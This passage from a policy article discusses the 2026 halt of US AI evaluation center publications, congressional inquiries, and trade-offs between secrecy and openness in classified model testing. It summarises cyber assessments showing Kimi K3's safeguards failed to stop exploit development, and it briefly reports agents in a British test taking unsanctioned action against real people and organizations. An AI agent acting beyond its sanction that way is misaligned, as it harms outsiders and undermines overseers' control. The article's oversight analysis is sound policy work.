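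The sources said the halt would last while the administration implemented the order, but they were less clear about the reason. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked the halt to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That may be the motive, but no official has said so on the record. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort". Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations.

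The halt did not cover everything. The center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, according to CAISI (2026). Six days later it published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with its British counterpart. Its other known publications since then are of different kinds:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
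|---|---|---|
| July 17 | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Kimi K3, with the British institute | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| October | DualChem, published by Scale AI | Chemistry benchmark |
| October 16 | Practices for handling runaway agents, with the NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance |
| November 24 | Draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user | Methods, for public comment |

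The simplest explanation is that the halt applied to American models, or that officials approved the Chinese assessments one at a time. Either would suit an administration that wants buyers to prefer American AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is consistent with both explanations, since its written findings give American results only as averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without names. The GLM-5.2 summary names GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 for comparison, so officials had not banned every mention of American models.

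It is hard to identify an assessment of an American model that the halt kept from the public. After the December 2024 test of o1, the center's published lists contained only Chinese models, so the halt did not interrupt a steady series of reports on American ones, though the center may have had some planned.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, included findings on censorship. The key findings from the later assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, cover its capabilities, safeguards and security, but not whether it repeats Communist Party positions. The 2025 AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to test for this and to publish the results "as appropriate".

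The Associated Press overstated when it reported in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Guidance came out in October, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared two weeks after the story. The claim may be true of model assessments since the summer. In late November the center's home page still featured GLM-5.2 as its news. Britain's AI Security Institute meanwhile kept publishing, and even reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

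### What Congress asked

Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on June 26. He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the center. He asked only that the two officials let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that published findings help private researchers build better tests, and that the center had warned American businesses away from insecure Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. Kratsios testified to a House committee in July, but FedScoop reported nothing from him about the halt.

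Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to six senior officials on August 3, more about the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than about the halt (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked which agencies evaluate risk, what part the center plays, whether independent experts can join the benchmarking, and how a company can rebut a finding. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous capability, and how they keep their treatment of developers with comparable models consistent. The senators wanted answers within 30 days.

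Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most direct questions. On August 13, Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for blocking the center's reports, and asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He set a deadline of September 1 for answers.

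No reply to any of the three letters appears to be public. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take over both chambers in January, but they have many other targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an oversight agenda that includes Nvidia's chip sales, surveillance tools and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The center's reports were not among the listed priorities.

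### What secrecy protects

The strongest reason to keep a result secret is that publishing it can help adversaries. A foreign intelligence service can use a published score to choose which model to steal, and it can learn from a description of the test which kinds of attack American testers know how to look for. Hickok, who opposed the order's secrecy, accepted that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect.

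The same reasoning should have applied to Kimi K3, but the government published its findings anyway. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. On July 23 the two institutes announced that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from developing exploits or attempting offensive cyber operations. The announcement could have attracted criminals to the model, but they would soon have been able to find this out themselves, and companies considering the model needed the warning.

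The case for secrecy is much stronger for an American model that its developer has neither released nor repaired. Publishing the test results could give attackers a head start, and withholding them does customers little harm because they can't yet buy the model. Most of the danger has passed once the developer has fixed the weakness. Software researchers have long handled flaws this way, telling the maker first and publishing after a repair.

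Secrecy also hides the testers' mistakes. Outsiders who can't see a test can't judge whether its threshold is sensible, its method works, or similar models get the same treatment. Outsiders could notice the mismatch between NIST's two scores for o1 only because both documents were public.

The Kimi K3 report shows how published methods help a careful reader judge a result. The institutes tested each model on a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten tries. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so that result alone is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

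A second, more informative test used 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20 tasks. The report also gives reasons to discount the results. The simulated network had no defenders, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark.

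Nobody outside the NSA's program can do this with a classified score. The companies being tested have had more say in the draft framework than independent experts. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited a report by The Information that the White House had sent the draft to the frontier laboratories for comment, and found no public version by the end of July. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to release the final version, CBS News reported.

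Hickok compared this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can examine. Unlike crash-test results, AI test results can contain attack techniques that a foreign government could use. But the comparison fits the parts of the process that contain no such techniques, such as who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object. Hickok also doubted that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify models for them. Such distrust of secret testing would make it harder for the administration to sell American AI abroad.

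### Ways to publish part of a result

The most familiar compromise is a public summary with a classified annex. Congress often asks for reports in that form, and the five senators requested one from the administration. The summary could explain the procedure and the decision, and the annex could hold the evidence for cleared members and staff. But the agency writes both parts, so people who can read only the summary have to trust that it matches the annex. A regular report to both the intelligence and science committees would let some people outside the executive branch compare the two.

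Another possibility is to publish the scores but keep the questions private, as Scale AI did with DualChem, according to FedScoop. The questions don't have to be classified to keep models from memorizing them, so the center can use them in unclassified work and discuss the results.

Even the scores on a classified benchmark can reveal too much. If officials published each model's score and which models they had labeled, anyone could narrow down the secret threshold. If a model that scored 55 percent was labeled and one that scored 50 was not, the threshold would lie between those figures. Officials could instead publish only the scores or only the labels, or give the scores as ranges.

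A third approach is to give outsiders access to the classified system so they can check the test. In the Federation of American Scientists memo that criticized the NSA's double role, Mingyan (Iris) Liu modeled the research centers' role on FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to authorize it. The same arrangement for AI models would catch some errors without exposing the questions, but the public would learn little more than it does now unless the assessors could publish something.

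The government has recommended more openness to companies than it practices in its own testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance asks developers to share details of runaway-agent incidents with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". Incidents differ from capability scores, and the guidance is voluntary. Still, the NSA endorsed the idea that an AI security problem can be serious enough to need secrecy at first and openness soon afterwards.

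### The lender's rules come with the loan

Using other agencies' classified information makes it harder for the center to publish, even when nobody orders it not to. Under Executive Order 13526, anyone who quotes, paraphrases or summarizes classified material must carry its classification into the new document. If a NIST statistician writes a paragraph about how a model did on the NSA's questions, the NSA's classification may apply to her paragraph, and she can't declassify it herself. The Department of Energy controls the release of nuclear design information.

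Classification rules don't necessarily keep a whole report secret. Authors mark each paragraph with its own level, so a reviewer can release the unclassified ones. But facts that are unclassified individually can become classified when combined, as might happen in a table comparing a dozen models on secret tests. A reviewer at the lending agency who is unsure has little to gain from approving the table, and the center can't overrule a refusal.

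The o1 evaluation could credit the NSA in public partly because NSA analysts gave opinions on public hacking puzzles, which kept secret questions out of the report. Such help suits a center that publishes its results, but it can't show how a model would do on problems the NSA keeps secret.

For tests that do need secret questions, the center could agree with the lending agency beforehand on what can be published. Agencies already write classification guides, which list the elements of a program and the classification level of each. A guide for a joint test could classify the questions and transcripts but leave unclassified the number of questions, the attempts allowed, the grading method and a rough result. The lending agency might well refuse, but the center would have its best chance of persuading it before the test, while the agency still wants the access to an unreleased model that the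 center can offer.
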